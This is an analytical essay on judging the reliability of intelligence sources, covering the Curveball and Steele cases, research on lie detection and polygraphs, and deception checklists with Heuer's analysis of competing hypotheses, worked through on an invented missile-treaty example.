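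Curveball did well on the analysts' checks. His descriptions were detailed and fitted what the analysts already believed, and American contractors who reproduced his design found that it worked. But a chemical engineer could probably invent a workable design. Suppose a genuine witness would describe a workable design 90% of the time, and an engineer making up the story would do so 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, which would raise the probability that the source is genuine from 50% to 60%.

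The estimate described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies "deemed credible". According to the Commission, this apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but a lay reader would have taken it as a judgement of the man.

### Warnings before the war

In May 2000 the Germans did allow one brief meeting. A Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA saw Curveball to check whether he had been exposed to a biological agent, as his story of the accident suggested. The result was inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a bad hangover. Early in 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. His hangover and later behavior suggested an unstable source more than a lying one, but his English should have made the Americans wonder what other false information the Germans had given them.

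The satellite photographs were a more serious problem. In 2001 two foreign services noted that the photographs showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trucks supposedly used. American analysts decided that the wall was temporary, or that Iraq had put it up to deceive satellites. They had some basis for this, because information from 1998 indicated that the Iraqis had broken part of the wall and rebuilt it. But analysts could use the same reasoning to explain away almost any error. When satellite images showed no mobile equipment at a site that another source had named, the analysts concluded that Iraq was hiding it.

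In April 2002 another foreign service that received Curveball's reports told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn, the chief of the CIA division that dealt with Germany had lunch with a German intelligence official and asked for access to Curveball. By the chief's account, the official replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and added that his service would deny this if asked publicly. The division chief thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other sources for the claim.

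In December one of his subordinates argued at a CIA meeting that the agency should not rely on Curveball. She pointed out that his reporting had improved markedly over time and declined after he received the equivalent of a green card. The details analysts had corroborated showed only that he had been to certain places, and some could have come from published material. The CIA's biological weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The official who had called the meeting trusted the analyst, and his summary played down the doubts. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, used Curveball's claims in a speech to the United Nations Security Council.

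### The dispute over who was told

The division chief told the Commission that, shortly before Powell's speech, he warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, that Curveball might be a fabricator. He recalled McLaughlin answering, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin said he remembered no such conversation and would never have let Powell use the material if anyone had raised these doubts. He did remember the biological weapons analyst assuring him that the reporting was credible. His official calendar listed a meeting with the division chief on 28 January, but McLaughlin said it was about something else, and one document from the time supports his account.

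McLaughlin also asked why nobody had put the German official's warning in a formal notice and withdrawn some or all of the reports. No one had objected when the estimate appeared or told him after the speech that the material was unreliable. His question is fair, although the officers who doubted Curveball may have assumed their superiors already knew.

Two colleagues remembered the division chief telling them about his conversation with McLaughlin. Their recollections are evidence that he told the story, but neither colleague witnessed the conversation. The Commission was confident that doubts reached McLaughlin in some form, though perhaps without the details that made them alarming. It found that criticism of Curveball weakened when officers put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy. Even the officer who attacked him at the December meeting had written in an email beforehand that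 Curveball had "some access to some of this information" and was possibly "embellishing, a bit". The email did not mention that a German official suspected Curveball of inventing his account.

### The three sources who seemed to agree

In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies treated three other people as corroborating Curveball. Each had supplied one report on mobile facilities, and none of those reports held up.

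One, another asylum seeker, reported in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities, but flatly contradicted this in October 2003. CIA analysts asked Defense HUMINT to find out why, but Defense HUMINT gave the Commission no further information. Nobody had recalled or corrected the original report.

Another report described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The CIA later discovered that the man credited with the report was not its direct source, and the foreign service involved refused to identify the person who was. An analyst could not rule out that this person had heard the story from someone connected with Curveball, so the agencies had no good basis for counting the report as independent.

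The remaining source was an Iraqi major whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, had brought to American attention. Defense HUMINT questioned him in February 2002. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged that he was making up information, and in May Defense HUMINT issued a formal warning to that effect, called a fabrication notice. It did not recall (withdraw) his report, however, and never attached the notice to it.

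Analysts therefore had to remember the warning and recognise when a report came from this man, which was not always obvious from the report itself. By July his information was appearing in intelligence assessments again. It reached the October estimate through a *Vanity Fair* article that quoted him as an unnamed defector. Powell then cited him as a major who had "confirmed" the mobile laboratories. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the fabrication notice attended both meetings held to check the speech, but didn't realise this was the same source.

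The Commission thought that a proper recall would probably have caught the error before the speech. But a recall would not have withdrawn the magazine article, so analysts would still have needed to identify the unnamed defector.

The support of several foreign services was also weaker than it looked. The services at a 2001 meeting all judged the core of Curveball's reporting reliable, but services that have read the same reports can't corroborate them by agreeing. *Case Study* attributes part of the Western consensus on Iraq's weapons to governments sharing information without saying who had supplied it. Curveball's reporting even influenced judgements about chemical weapons. CIA analysts who had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a chemical programme changed their minds because they thought a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

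### How the CIA withdrew the reports

After the invasion, American analysts could speak to the people Curveball had named. They all denied knowing about a mobile weapons programme, and its supposed designers had never heard of him. His supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year the programme supposedly began. Relatives said he was abroad in 1998, when the fatal accident supposedly happened, and travel records later confirmed it.

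By the end of October 2003 the analysts in Iraq believed Curveball's reporting was "all false", but the CIA did not recall it until May 2004. Some managers hoped investigators in Iraq would still find something, and did not want to disown him before the agency had met him. The CIA's inspector general also found strong disagreements among the analysts. According to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst who argued that Curveball had lied was accused of "making waves" and had to leave the office. The Commission's *List of Findings and Recommendations* criticised the CIA's weapons analysis centre for actively discouraging analysts from investigating errors.

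The Germans finally let the CIA question Curveball in March 2004, after its director, George Tenet, intervened personally. Several senior German officers had threatened to resign if the Americans got access. The interviewers showed Curveball satellite photographs of a wall that contradicted his account, and he could not or would not explain it. The CIA concluded that he had probably invented the story to get permanent asylum. It found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress had coached him.

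### Checking a source without meeting him

The Commission rejected the idea that validation was impossible without access. A receiving service can try the checks below, each listed with what the Americans learned from it about Curveball.

| Check | Result in Curveball's case |
|---|---|
| Compare the reports with photographs | In 2001 a wall appeared where he had described a route for trucks |
| Ask which details were already public | By early 2003 it was clear that much of what analysts could confirm came from published material or from places that may not have been restricted |
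| Compare the reports with the source's personal circumstances | They improved before he got residence and declined afterwards |
| Ask other services that receive the reports | In April 2002 one said that parts of his behaviour resembled a fabricator's |
| Ask the handling service privately as well as officially | In autumn 2002 an official expressed doubts that the service would publicly deny |
| Request transcripts of the questions and answers | The CIA asked 12 days before Powell's speech and did not have them three days later |
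| Check employment and travel | After the invasion, investigators found that he had been dismissed and had been abroad |
| Talk to people who knew him | In 2003 supposed colleagues did not know him, and friends called him a liar |

The checks on his past did the most damage to his credibility, because he could not change where he had worked or travelled. They were probably very hard to make while Saddam Hussein was in power. Most of the other checks could be made before the war, and some took little effort. None of these proved he was lying, but they should have lowered confidence in him well before October 2002.

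A transcript is worth requesting early because it shows whether a source volunteered a detail or an interviewer suggested it, which a receiver cannot tell from a summary alone. In spring 2003, Curveball was shown photographs of two trailers that American forces had captured in Iraq, and he identified parts like those he had described. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen. Asking him to pick the right vehicle from photographs of several kinds would have been a better test.

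The receiving service can also press harder for a meeting. The Commission thought that CIA leaders should have done so, even if it considerably damaged relations with the Germans, because so much depended on this source. If the handling service still refuses, the receiving service can tell its readers that nobody on its side has met the source and how much of the conclusion depends on his or her reports. The Commission did not want services to ignore unvetted sources altogether, since foreign services are sometimes the only way to learn anything about a closed country.

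### The source behind the Steele reports

The FBI faced a different version of the problem with Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer who wrote reports in 2016 alleging ties between Donald Trump's campaign and Russia. Its agents could question Steele, but much of his information came from other people, particularly a person investigators called the Primary Sub-source. Even if Steele had a good record, that would therefore have been weak evidence that the claims were true.

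The FBI was already investigating the Trump campaign when its investigators received Steele's reports. It used the reports in applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former campaign adviser, and the court issued its first order in October 2016. Steele would not reveal his network, according to The Washington Times (2019), but the FBI itself identified the sub-source and interviewed him three times in 2017.

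The FBI got the access that Defense HUMINT never had, but only after it had begun to rely on the reports. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) found that the sub-source's January 2017 interview raised significant questions about Steele's reliability. For example, Steele had attributed a claim involving WikiLeaks to a telephone call, but the sub-source did not recall any mention of WikiLeaks during that call. Two later applications to the court left out what the FBI had learned from the interview, so the judges had to decide on the surveillance without it.

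The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General did not try to determine independently whether other evidence supported Steele's claims, so its findings concern how the FBI handled them. Its report, published on 9 December 2019, said in several places that the sub-source had "no discussion" of WikiLeaks on the call, when he had told the FBI in the interview only that he did not recall any. The office corrected the wording later that month. The auditors made this error despite having access to the FBI's records, so a service that receives only another service's summary should allow for similar errors.

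## Interviews and polygraphs

When FBI agents finally questioned the sub-source behind the Steele reports, they learned something by comparing his answers with what Steele had written. They would probably have learned very little from watching his face.

### Judging by eye

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They judged 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies, so the likelihood ratio of that judgment is only about 1.2. If a handler thinks there is a 20% chance that a source is lying, and then judges from the interview that the source is lying, the estimate should rise to about 23%.

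Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists do no better than students, and people who are confident in their judgments are no more accurate than those who are hesitant. People in many cultures believe that liars avoid eye contact (Levine, 2018), but researchers have examined 158 supposed signs of lying and found that most had no connection with it and the rest were generally weak. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) concluded that people fail mainly because there is little to see, rather than because they look for the wrong signs. If so, teaching officers to watch more carefully can't improve their accuracy much.

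Some people also just look honest. Bond and DePaulo later found that observers believed credible-looking liars more often than truthful people who seemed shifty, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*. An opponent can therefore choose a dangle who looks honest.

The 54% figure also depends on experimenters' habit of making half the statements lies, which *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines. Because people tend to believe what they hear, the same judges would be right about 60% of the time if one statement in ten were a lie, but only 48% of the time if nine in ten were. CIA officers meeting their Cuban agents in the 1980s faced something like the second case.

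### Helping an honest source remember

The cognitive interview, which American psychologists developed in the 1980s, is for witnesses who want to help. An officer using it with the woman who reported a night shift at the missile factory would first ask her to picture the yard on a particular night and recall the weather, the noise and what she had been doing beforehand. She would then describe everything she remembers, even details that seem trivial, while the officer listens without interrupting. The officer may ask her to go through the events backwards, or to describe what the guard at the gate would have seen. The officer would ask specific questions last, worded so that they don't suggest an answer.

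Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010), in *The Cognitive Interview*, pooled 46 published articles and found that the cognitive interview produced a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors. Witnesses were no more likely to invent things, and older adults gained more than younger ones. This is the strongest evidence for any interview method here, but the research assumes that the interviewee is willing to report, as *How intelligence interviewees mentally identify relevant information* points out. The method helps an honest source who has forgotten or muddled something but won't make a liar honest, though a long account gives the officer more to check.

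Some sources can't meet an interviewer. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) found that an interview that witnesses fill in themselves produced more correct details but also more incorrect ones. In a more recent experiment, *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, describing a film to a chatbot improved people's recall of it in a later interview with a person.

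### Holding back what the interviewer knows

Suppose a border record shows that the woman was abroad in the first week of March, when she says she watched the night shift arrive. If the officer opens with the record, she can say she meant the second week. Under the strategic use of evidence, the officer holds the record back, asks for a general account of March, and then asks whether she missed any shifts or travelled that spring. She will probably mention the trip if she is honest and got the week wrong, but if she is lying she may deny it, and the officer can then produce the record. This goes further than asking a question with a known answer, because she commits to a whole story before she knows which part matters.

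The officer can also reveal the evidence gradually, starting with vague details and moving to more specific ones. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* warns that showing too much too early can produce unreliable statements and make it easier to lie convincingly.

In a Swedish experiment, police recruits who used the technique on mock suspects judged 85% of them correctly, compared with 56% for recruits who relied on their own skills. The difference is large, but it comes from one study of a simple event. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more than innocent ones, and that late or gradual disclosure draws more contradictions from the guilty than early disclosure. It also found signs that small studies were reporting inflated effects, and advises considerable caution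 about the size of the effects.

The CIA's 2004 interview with Curveball worked similarly, since he had committed himself to an account in his reports long before anyone showed him the photographs of the wall. The technique carries a risk for intelligence services that police rarely face, because showing a source a satellite photograph may reveal to an opponent what the satellite can see.

### Scoring what the source said

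Other methods look for differences between the words of honest and invented accounts. Researchers give the gap between truth-tellers and liars on each measure in standard deviations, using statistics called g or d. If half the statements are lies, someone scoring them on a measure with a gap of 0.5 can sort about 60% of them correctly, and with a gap of 1, about 69%.

The verifiability approach assumes that liars avoid details someone could check, such as a companion's name or a card payment. *The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues, 2021) found that truth-tellers gave more checkable details than liars (g = 0.42) and that these made up a larger share of their accounts (g = 0.49). A separate meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), put both differences at 0.49, with a plausible range of 0.25 to 0.74. Both papers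 call for more replication.

In the second analysis, the gap was larger for suspects' alibis and smaller when people had an incentive to appear credible. This is a problem for checking sources, because a person who wants asylum or money always has such an incentive. An honest clerk in a secret factory would also be at a disadvantage, because outsiders can't check most of what she knows.

Reality monitoring comes from research on how people distinguish memories from things they have imagined. A coder reads the transcript and looks for sights, sounds, places, times and feelings, which real memories tend to contain. Criteria-based content analysis is a longer checklist that German psychologists developed to assess children's allegations of sexual abuse. The coder gives credit for quoted conversation, unexpected complications, spontaneous corrections and admissions of having forgotten something.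 The idea is that such details are hard to invent, and that liars avoid admitting they have forgotten something because they think it sounds bad.

Early pooling of several dozen studies gave the two methods a combined effect size of about 1.03, which would mean sorting 70% of statements correctly. Simulations later showed that the usual pooling methods can find an effect where there is none if disappointing results tend to stay unpublished. Oberlader, Quinten and colleagues therefore reanalysed 71 studies with several corrections for this problem in *Validity of content-based techniques for credibility assessment* (2021). The one correction that performed well in their tests still gave moderate to large effects, but the studies varied too much for a precise figure. In the thesis behind this work, *Meta-Analyses on the Validity of Verbal Tools for Credibility Assessment* (2019), Oberlader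 reports that the estimates ranged from no effect to a large one, depending on the correction. Scientific Content Analysis, a commercial rival, failed to distinguish truths from lies, and Oberlader advises against using it.

Field studies are more encouraging, but there are few of them. *A systematic review of the validity of Criteria-based Content Analysis* (Sporer and Masip, 2024) found 14 good enough to include, six of them on child sexual abuse. *A Meta-Analysis of Field Studies on Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (Sporer, Hauch and colleagues, 2025) found that individual criteria separated true from false accounts much better than most cues to deception do, though the effects varied with the proportion of true accounts in each study. It is unclear how well these results apply to a clerk describing missile production.

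The simplest measure of truthfulness is how much detail a person gives. Amado and colleagues' 2016 review found it the best of the frequently studied verbal cues, with an effect size of 0.55, according to *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021). Practitioners tell the researchers that they can't count details during an interview. A recording would let them count afterwards, but Curveball's fabricated reports were also full of detail.

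All these methods look for signs that someone is describing an experience they never had, but a controlled source may not need to invent experiences. GTPROLOGUE, for example, had supervised surveillance teams and could have described the work vividly and at length.

### Scoring by machine

Computers can now do the scoring, after learning from labelled examples which patterns of words go with true and false statements. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled 3,653 such models in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* and found an average accuracy of 74.4%, similar to the figures for hand-scored methods. They suggest a ceiling of 70% to 75% for every approach that relies on words.

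Newer technology has hardly raised accuracy. Language models adapted to the task did 3.5 percentage points better than simple statistical models, while large language models, which mostly worked from instructions alone, did about one point worse.

Even 74% probably overstates accuracy in interviews with sources. Of the reports, 42% were about fake online reviews, and only 12% used statements that could be fully verified. For data from face-to-face experiments, the predicted accuracy was 62%, with a margin of error from below chance to 76%. Models also lose accuracy on material from a new source, and some have dropped to chance when the subject changed. For example, a model trained on lies about opinions failed on lies about intentions.

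If a model did get 74% of both lies and truths right, its likelihood ratio would be about 2.9. If it flagged a source whom the service thought 10% likely to be lying, the probability that the source was lying would rise to about 24%. That could justify another interview but not much more.

Lies are harder to detect in mostly true accounts. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested models on accounts that mixed a few lies with the truth, as exaggerators usually do, and the best model reached 64% accuracy. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, found that most lies reworded by a language model got past an automated classifier. This matters most for written tips, where nobody can see whether a person or a model chose the words.

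### How a polygraph test works

A polygraph records breathing, heart activity and sweating while a person answers questions. The examiner infers from the pattern of reactions whether the person is lying.

In the comparison-question test, the examiner goes through all the questions with the person beforehand. Some are relevant, such as "Has another service told you what to say to us?" Others are vague and concern past conduct, such as "Have you ever betrayed someone who trusted you?" Most people have done something of the kind, but the examiner encourages the person to deny it. The theory is that a truthful person will worry more about the vague question, and a liar more about the relevant one. The examiner runs through the list several times and compares the reactions. If they are about equal, the result is inconclusive.

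The test's weak point is its assumption about how truthful people react. A genuine volunteer may be terrified by the relevant question, because failing it could mean losing her only chance of help. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an American scientific body, cites evidence that truthful people may react as liars would when others believe they are guilty. A defector facing suspicious officers is in a similar position.

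The concealed information test instead checks whether a person knows particular facts. Suppose a service has learned the code name of an opponent's operation and wants to know whether a volunteer is part of that operation. The examiner reads out the real name among four invented ones, and the volunteer denies knowing any of them. If she doesn't know the real name, she has about a one in five chance of reacting to it most strongly. With four such questions, she would react most strongly to the right answer every time in only about one test in 625.

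This design is much sounder, and Japanese police use it routinely. But it requires the service to already know several facts that a genuine volunteer could not have heard. The CIA knew no such facts about the operation behind GTPROLOGUE, and if it had, it would have had little need for the test.

### Accuracy and the problem of rare spies

The National Research Council based its estimates of polygraph accuracy on 57 studies of tests about specific incidents, such as a mock theft. It concluded that these tests tell liars from truth-tellers "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". Most of the research was poor, and the estimates were almost certainly higher than the accuracy examiners achieve in the field. Screening is harder, because a question like "Have you ever revealed classified information?" can confuse even an honest person.

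To show what this means for screening, the council imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. It assumed an accuracy score of 0.90, which is higher than the evidence supports, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The examiner can choose how readily to fail people.

| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal staff who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
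| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |

The council judged polygraph testing too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in security screening. Congress had told the Department of Energy to take the review into account, but the argument continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options from expanding the screening to abolishing it.

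Testing volunteers is a different problem, because false ones are much more common among volunteers than spies are among laboratory staff. At the sensitive setting, 80% of spies and 16% of loyal people fail, a likelihood ratio of 5. If half of a service's volunteers were false, a failed test would raise the probability that a particular one was false from 50% to 83%, and a pass would lower it to 19%. That would be useful evidence if the test were as accurate against people whom a hostile service had prepared, but the council thought it might not be. Conscious effort can alter everything the machine measures, and people who pose major security threats have the strongest reasons to learn how.

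Supporters and critics have disagreed since then. In 2011 the American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body, published a review that put the accuracy of the techniques it approved at about 87%, excluding inconclusive results. In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the research since 2003 and concluded that its quality had barely improved and that the council's verdict still stood.

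Much of this dispute is about how researchers establish who was lying. Field studies often rely on confessions, which examiners usually get by questioning people who failed the test. The critics are right that these studies fail to count the test's mistakes when liars pass, because nobody presses those people for a confession.

Examiners do get real admissions, and the council accepted that screening probably deters some people and prompts others to confess. These benefits come from people's belief that the polygraph works, so they would exist, at least for a while, even if it didn't.

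### Spies, agents and defectors who took the test

Aldrich Ames passed CIA polygraphs in 1986 and 1991, while he was selling the agency's secrets to Moscow. He had asked the KGB for advice before the first test, and it told him to sleep well, relax and be friendly to the examiner. His passing results probably made it easier for investigators to look elsewhere.

The Cuban case was worse because it involved so many people. In 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a defecting Cuban intelligence officer, exposed the CIA's false agents in Cuba, several of whom had passed polygraphs. Because one service had chosen and prepared them all, their test results were no more independent than reports that share an origin, though an officer might have taken each pass as further proof that the network was sound.

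The CIA polygraphed Yuri Nosenko in 1964, 1966 and 1968. Before the first test, officers arranged for the examiner to tell him he had failed, whatever the charts showed, to put pressure on him. He failed the 1966 tests too, while still in solitary confinement. He passed in 1968, after officers who doubted the case against him had taken over. Each result agreed with the opinion of the people in charge at the time. In the late 1970s, a polygraph expert working for a congressional committee thought the 1966 tests were the most reliable, although the CIA had by then accepted Nosenko as genuine.

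A polygraph did give a useful warning before the Iraq war. The Iraqi National Congress had put forward Adnan al-Haideri, an engineer who said he had worked on hidden weapons sites. A CIA examiner tested him in Thailand in December 2001 and concluded that he was lying. Like the fabrication notice on the Iraqi major, the warning did not stop the claim. *The New York Times* published al-Haideri's story days later, and a White House paper on Iraq cited him in September 2002. When investigators took him back to Iraq after the invasion, he could not show them any such site.

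The polygraph also helped to catch Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia. After he did badly on routine tests in 1995, investigators examined his travel and bank deposits and found the evidence used to convict him. The council recommended using a failed test this way, as a reason to investigate further rather than as proof of guilt.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What it yields |
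|---|---|---|
| Cognitive interview | A willing person and a trained interviewer, though written versions exist | More correct details and a few more errors |
| Strategic use of evidence | A person who will talk, a trained interviewer, and facts the person doesn't know the interviewer has | Contradictions to investigate |
| Verifiability approach | A full statement, and ideally the means to check it | A weak sign of honesty, plus leads |
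| Content analysis and reality monitoring | A transcript of free recall and a trained coder | A moderate sign that the person lived through the event |
| Machine scoring | Text, and a model trained on similar statements | A weak to moderate sign of lying |
| Comparison-question polygraph | The person present and consenting, and an examiner | A disputed sign of lying, and sometimes an admission |
| Concealed information test | The person present and consenting, an examiner, and several secret facts | Evidence that the person knows those facts |

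Most of the methods in the table cannot be used on an anonymous letter. Its recipient can check the details and perhaps score the text, though a short letter gives little to score. Both polygraph tests also require consent, and a refusal is hard to interpret because a controlled source might refuse for fear of failing, but so might an honest one who has read the research.

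## Deception checklists and competing hypotheses for a single report

An analyst who can't question the source has to test the report on paper. Two well-known American aids for this are a set of four checklists for spotting deception by an opponent and the analysis of competing hypotheses, a way of comparing several explanations of the same evidence. In 2004, after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, Congress required US agencies to use techniques of this general kind.

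Suppose a treaty bans long-range missiles and an intelligence service suspects one state of cheating. An electrician from that state contacts the service through his cousin, who lives in a neighbouring country. He says that in March he wired an underground hall beneath a cement works and saw four missile casings there. He wants money, and visas for his family. The neighbouring country is a rival of the accused state and wants sanctions against it, which the treaty's members will vote on next month. Nobody else has reported the hall.

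### The four checklists

The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* credits the checklists to Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst who published them in a handbook. The table paraphrases their main questions.

| Checklist | Questions for the analyst |
|---|---|
| MOM: motive, opportunity and means | What would the opponent gain by deceiving us? Through what channels could it reach us? What would it suffer if we found out? Would it have to give up real secrets to be believed? Could it learn whether the deception was working? |
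| POP: past opposition practices | Has this opponent deceived people before? Does this case resemble the earlier ones? If not, have circumstances changed in a way that would explain a new approach? |
| MOSES: manipulability of sources | Could the opponent control or influence the source? Why do we think the source reliable? Did the source have direct access? How good is the source's record? |
| EVE: evaluation of evidence | Has someone checked every link in the chain, including sub-sources and translations? Do the critical details check out? Do other kinds of intelligence agree? Is anything missing that we would expect to see? |

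The vote gives the neighbouring country an obvious motive to deceive, and the cousin gives it a channel. It would risk little, since the story contains none of its own secrets and it could deny knowing the electrician. Its diplomats would also hear how the other members reacted. The analyst should then ask the same questions about the accused state, which might want inspectors to dig up an innocent cement works and look foolish. The checklists don't specify whom to suspect, so an analyst can easily stop after the first candidate.

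If the neighbour also circulated a forged document before an earlier vote, a plant is more likely. But a clean history would do little to rule one out, as the CIA found with GTPROLOGUE.

The electrician has no record, so he is rated F for reliability in the NATO code. He says he saw the casings himself, though he may not know what a missile casing looks like. The rival could put pressure on his cousin. A payroll record confirms that his firm sent him to the works in March, and satellite photographs show a new power line. But no photograph shows a lorry long enough to carry a casing, though a careful analyst would expect to see one.

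The analyst now has a page of reasons for suspicion, but most of them would also apply to an honest source. An honest electrician could easily have a cousin abroad and want to leave, and the rival would be lobbying for sanctions whether or not the electrician existed. The checklists come with no rule for weighing the answers. They are useful mainly for prompting questions that an analyst in a hurry might skip, such as who introduced the source.

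The checklists also suit some false reports better than others. MOM and POP concern an opposing government, but Curveball apparently lied for his own benefit, and Iraq's government had little reason to persuade the West that it had biological weapons. An analyst using those two might have been reassured. MOSES and EVE would have raised the right doubts, about Curveball's access and the wall across his lorries' route.

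### Heuer's method

The electrician's report could be true, but he might also have been mistaken, invented it for the reward, or passed on something the rival planted. The analysis of competing hypotheses compares all four explanations at once. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he had written for CIA analysts, mostly between 1978 and 1986, describes the method in eight steps:

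1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the significant evidence, including evidence that is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and judge how well each item fits each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and delete evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Compare the hypotheses by trying to disprove them. The one with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
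6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and not just the favourite.
8. Name future events that would show that the conclusion is wrong.

Heuer thought people naturally look for evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias), so the analyst counts only the evidence against each hypothesis. Later versions of the method rate evidence on a five-point scale from "very inconsistent" to "very consistent", and neutral or consistent evidence scores zero.

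Suppose the service has also learned that the electrician described an unusual lifting bracket on the casings. The service knows about the bracket from a secret source, and as far as it knows, nobody has published it. In the matrix below, 1 means the evidence is inconsistent with the hypothesis and 2 means it is very inconsistent.

| Evidence | True | Mistaken | Invented for reward | Planted by the rival |
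|---|---|---|---|---|
| His firm sent him to the works in March | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The works has a new power line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| His wiring diagram is competent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He wants money and visas | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He told the same story twice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He described the bracket | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| No photograph shows a long lorry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

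The five rows of zeros contain the evidence that makes the report look solid, but they don't help the analyst choose between the hypotheses. A swindler might well have worked at the site and drawn a competent diagram, and a rival would look for a messenger who had worked there and could draw one. A mistaken man could give the same account twice because he believes it. At step 4 the analyst should delete all five rows, which leaves only the bracket and the missing lorry.

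By Heuer's rule, the best hypothesis is that the rival planted the report. At step 6 the analyst asks how much this depends on the two remaining rows. "Planted" stays at zero whatever the analyst changes, but other hypotheses can tie with it. If the photographs cover only one day in five, the missing lorry is weak evidence, and without it "true" also scores zero. If the bracket turns out to have appeared in a trade magazine, "mistaken" and "invented" drop to zero as well. The analyst could also remove the point against "true" by supposing that the state hid the lorries, as American analysts supposed that Iraq had hidden some of the missing evidence there.

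### Why a good deception fits everything

The "planted" hypothesis scores zero contradictions because the rival can choose what the report says. A competent deceiver picks a messenger with real access, includes details the service can confirm, and leaves out anything it can disprove. If something still doesn't fit, the analyst can attribute it to a clumsy deceiver or a double bluff. Counting contradictions therefore favours deception in almost any case, including many where the source is honest. The CIA officers who believed in the Monster Plot reasoned in much the same way about Soviet defectors.

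The remedy is to use Bayes' rule and ask how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. Suppose the analyst starts with "true" at 30%, "mistaken" at 20%, "invented" at 40% and "planted" at 10%. A man who had really seen the casings might mention the bracket 30% of the time. The rival might know about it and include it 6% of the time, and a confused man or a swindler might each hit on it 1% of the time. The photographs might miss the lorries 60% of the time if there were casings, and would never show such lorries if there weren't.

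On these figures, the probability that the report is true rises to 82%, and the probability that it was planted ends at 9%. In the matrix, both hypotheses scored zero for the bracket, although a true report was five times as likely as a planted one to mention it. "Planted" would have to start out three times as likely as "true" for the two to end up equally likely.

The probabilities change if the rival's spies have already photographed the casings. The rival might then include the bracket in a planted report 60% of the time to make the story convincing, which would put "planted" at 50% and "true" at 45%. So it would probably help most to find out what the rival knows about the casings. The service could also ask the electrician about something the rival is unlikely to know, or look into whom the cousin has been meeting.

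### Tests of the method

In his book's chapter "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses", Heuer called the method "a surprisingly effective, proven process", though there was little proof at the time. In a January 2000 paper, Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared it with less formal approaches and reported significant advantages (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues tested 24 people and found that the method reduced confirmation bias only in those with no experience of analysis.

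Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, ran a larger test with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. They trained a randomly chosen half in the method for half a day, then asked all 50 to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. They could also assume that their information about the man was accurate. If the characteristics are independent, Bayes' rule makes the Conda tribe the most likely, at 46%.

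Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose the Conda, compared with eight of the 24 untrained ones who gave an answer (33%). If everyone had guessed, about six in each group would have chosen it. The training did change how people worked. Twenty trained analysts considered which characteristics were informative, compared with eight untrained ones, and 15 tested how much their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one untrained analyst.

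But only three of the trained analysts used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the untrained ones. Heuer's method gives no guidance on such starting probabilities. Without them, the Acanda tribe, which makes up only 5% of the population, looks about as likely as the Conda.

Most trained analysts also didn't follow Heuer's central rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Only five did, while 19 counted supporting evidence as well. The experiment therefore shows how analysts use the method after half a day's training, but it can't show how well the method would work if they followed it exactly. Their departure from the rule is understandable, though, because the rule throws away useful evidence.

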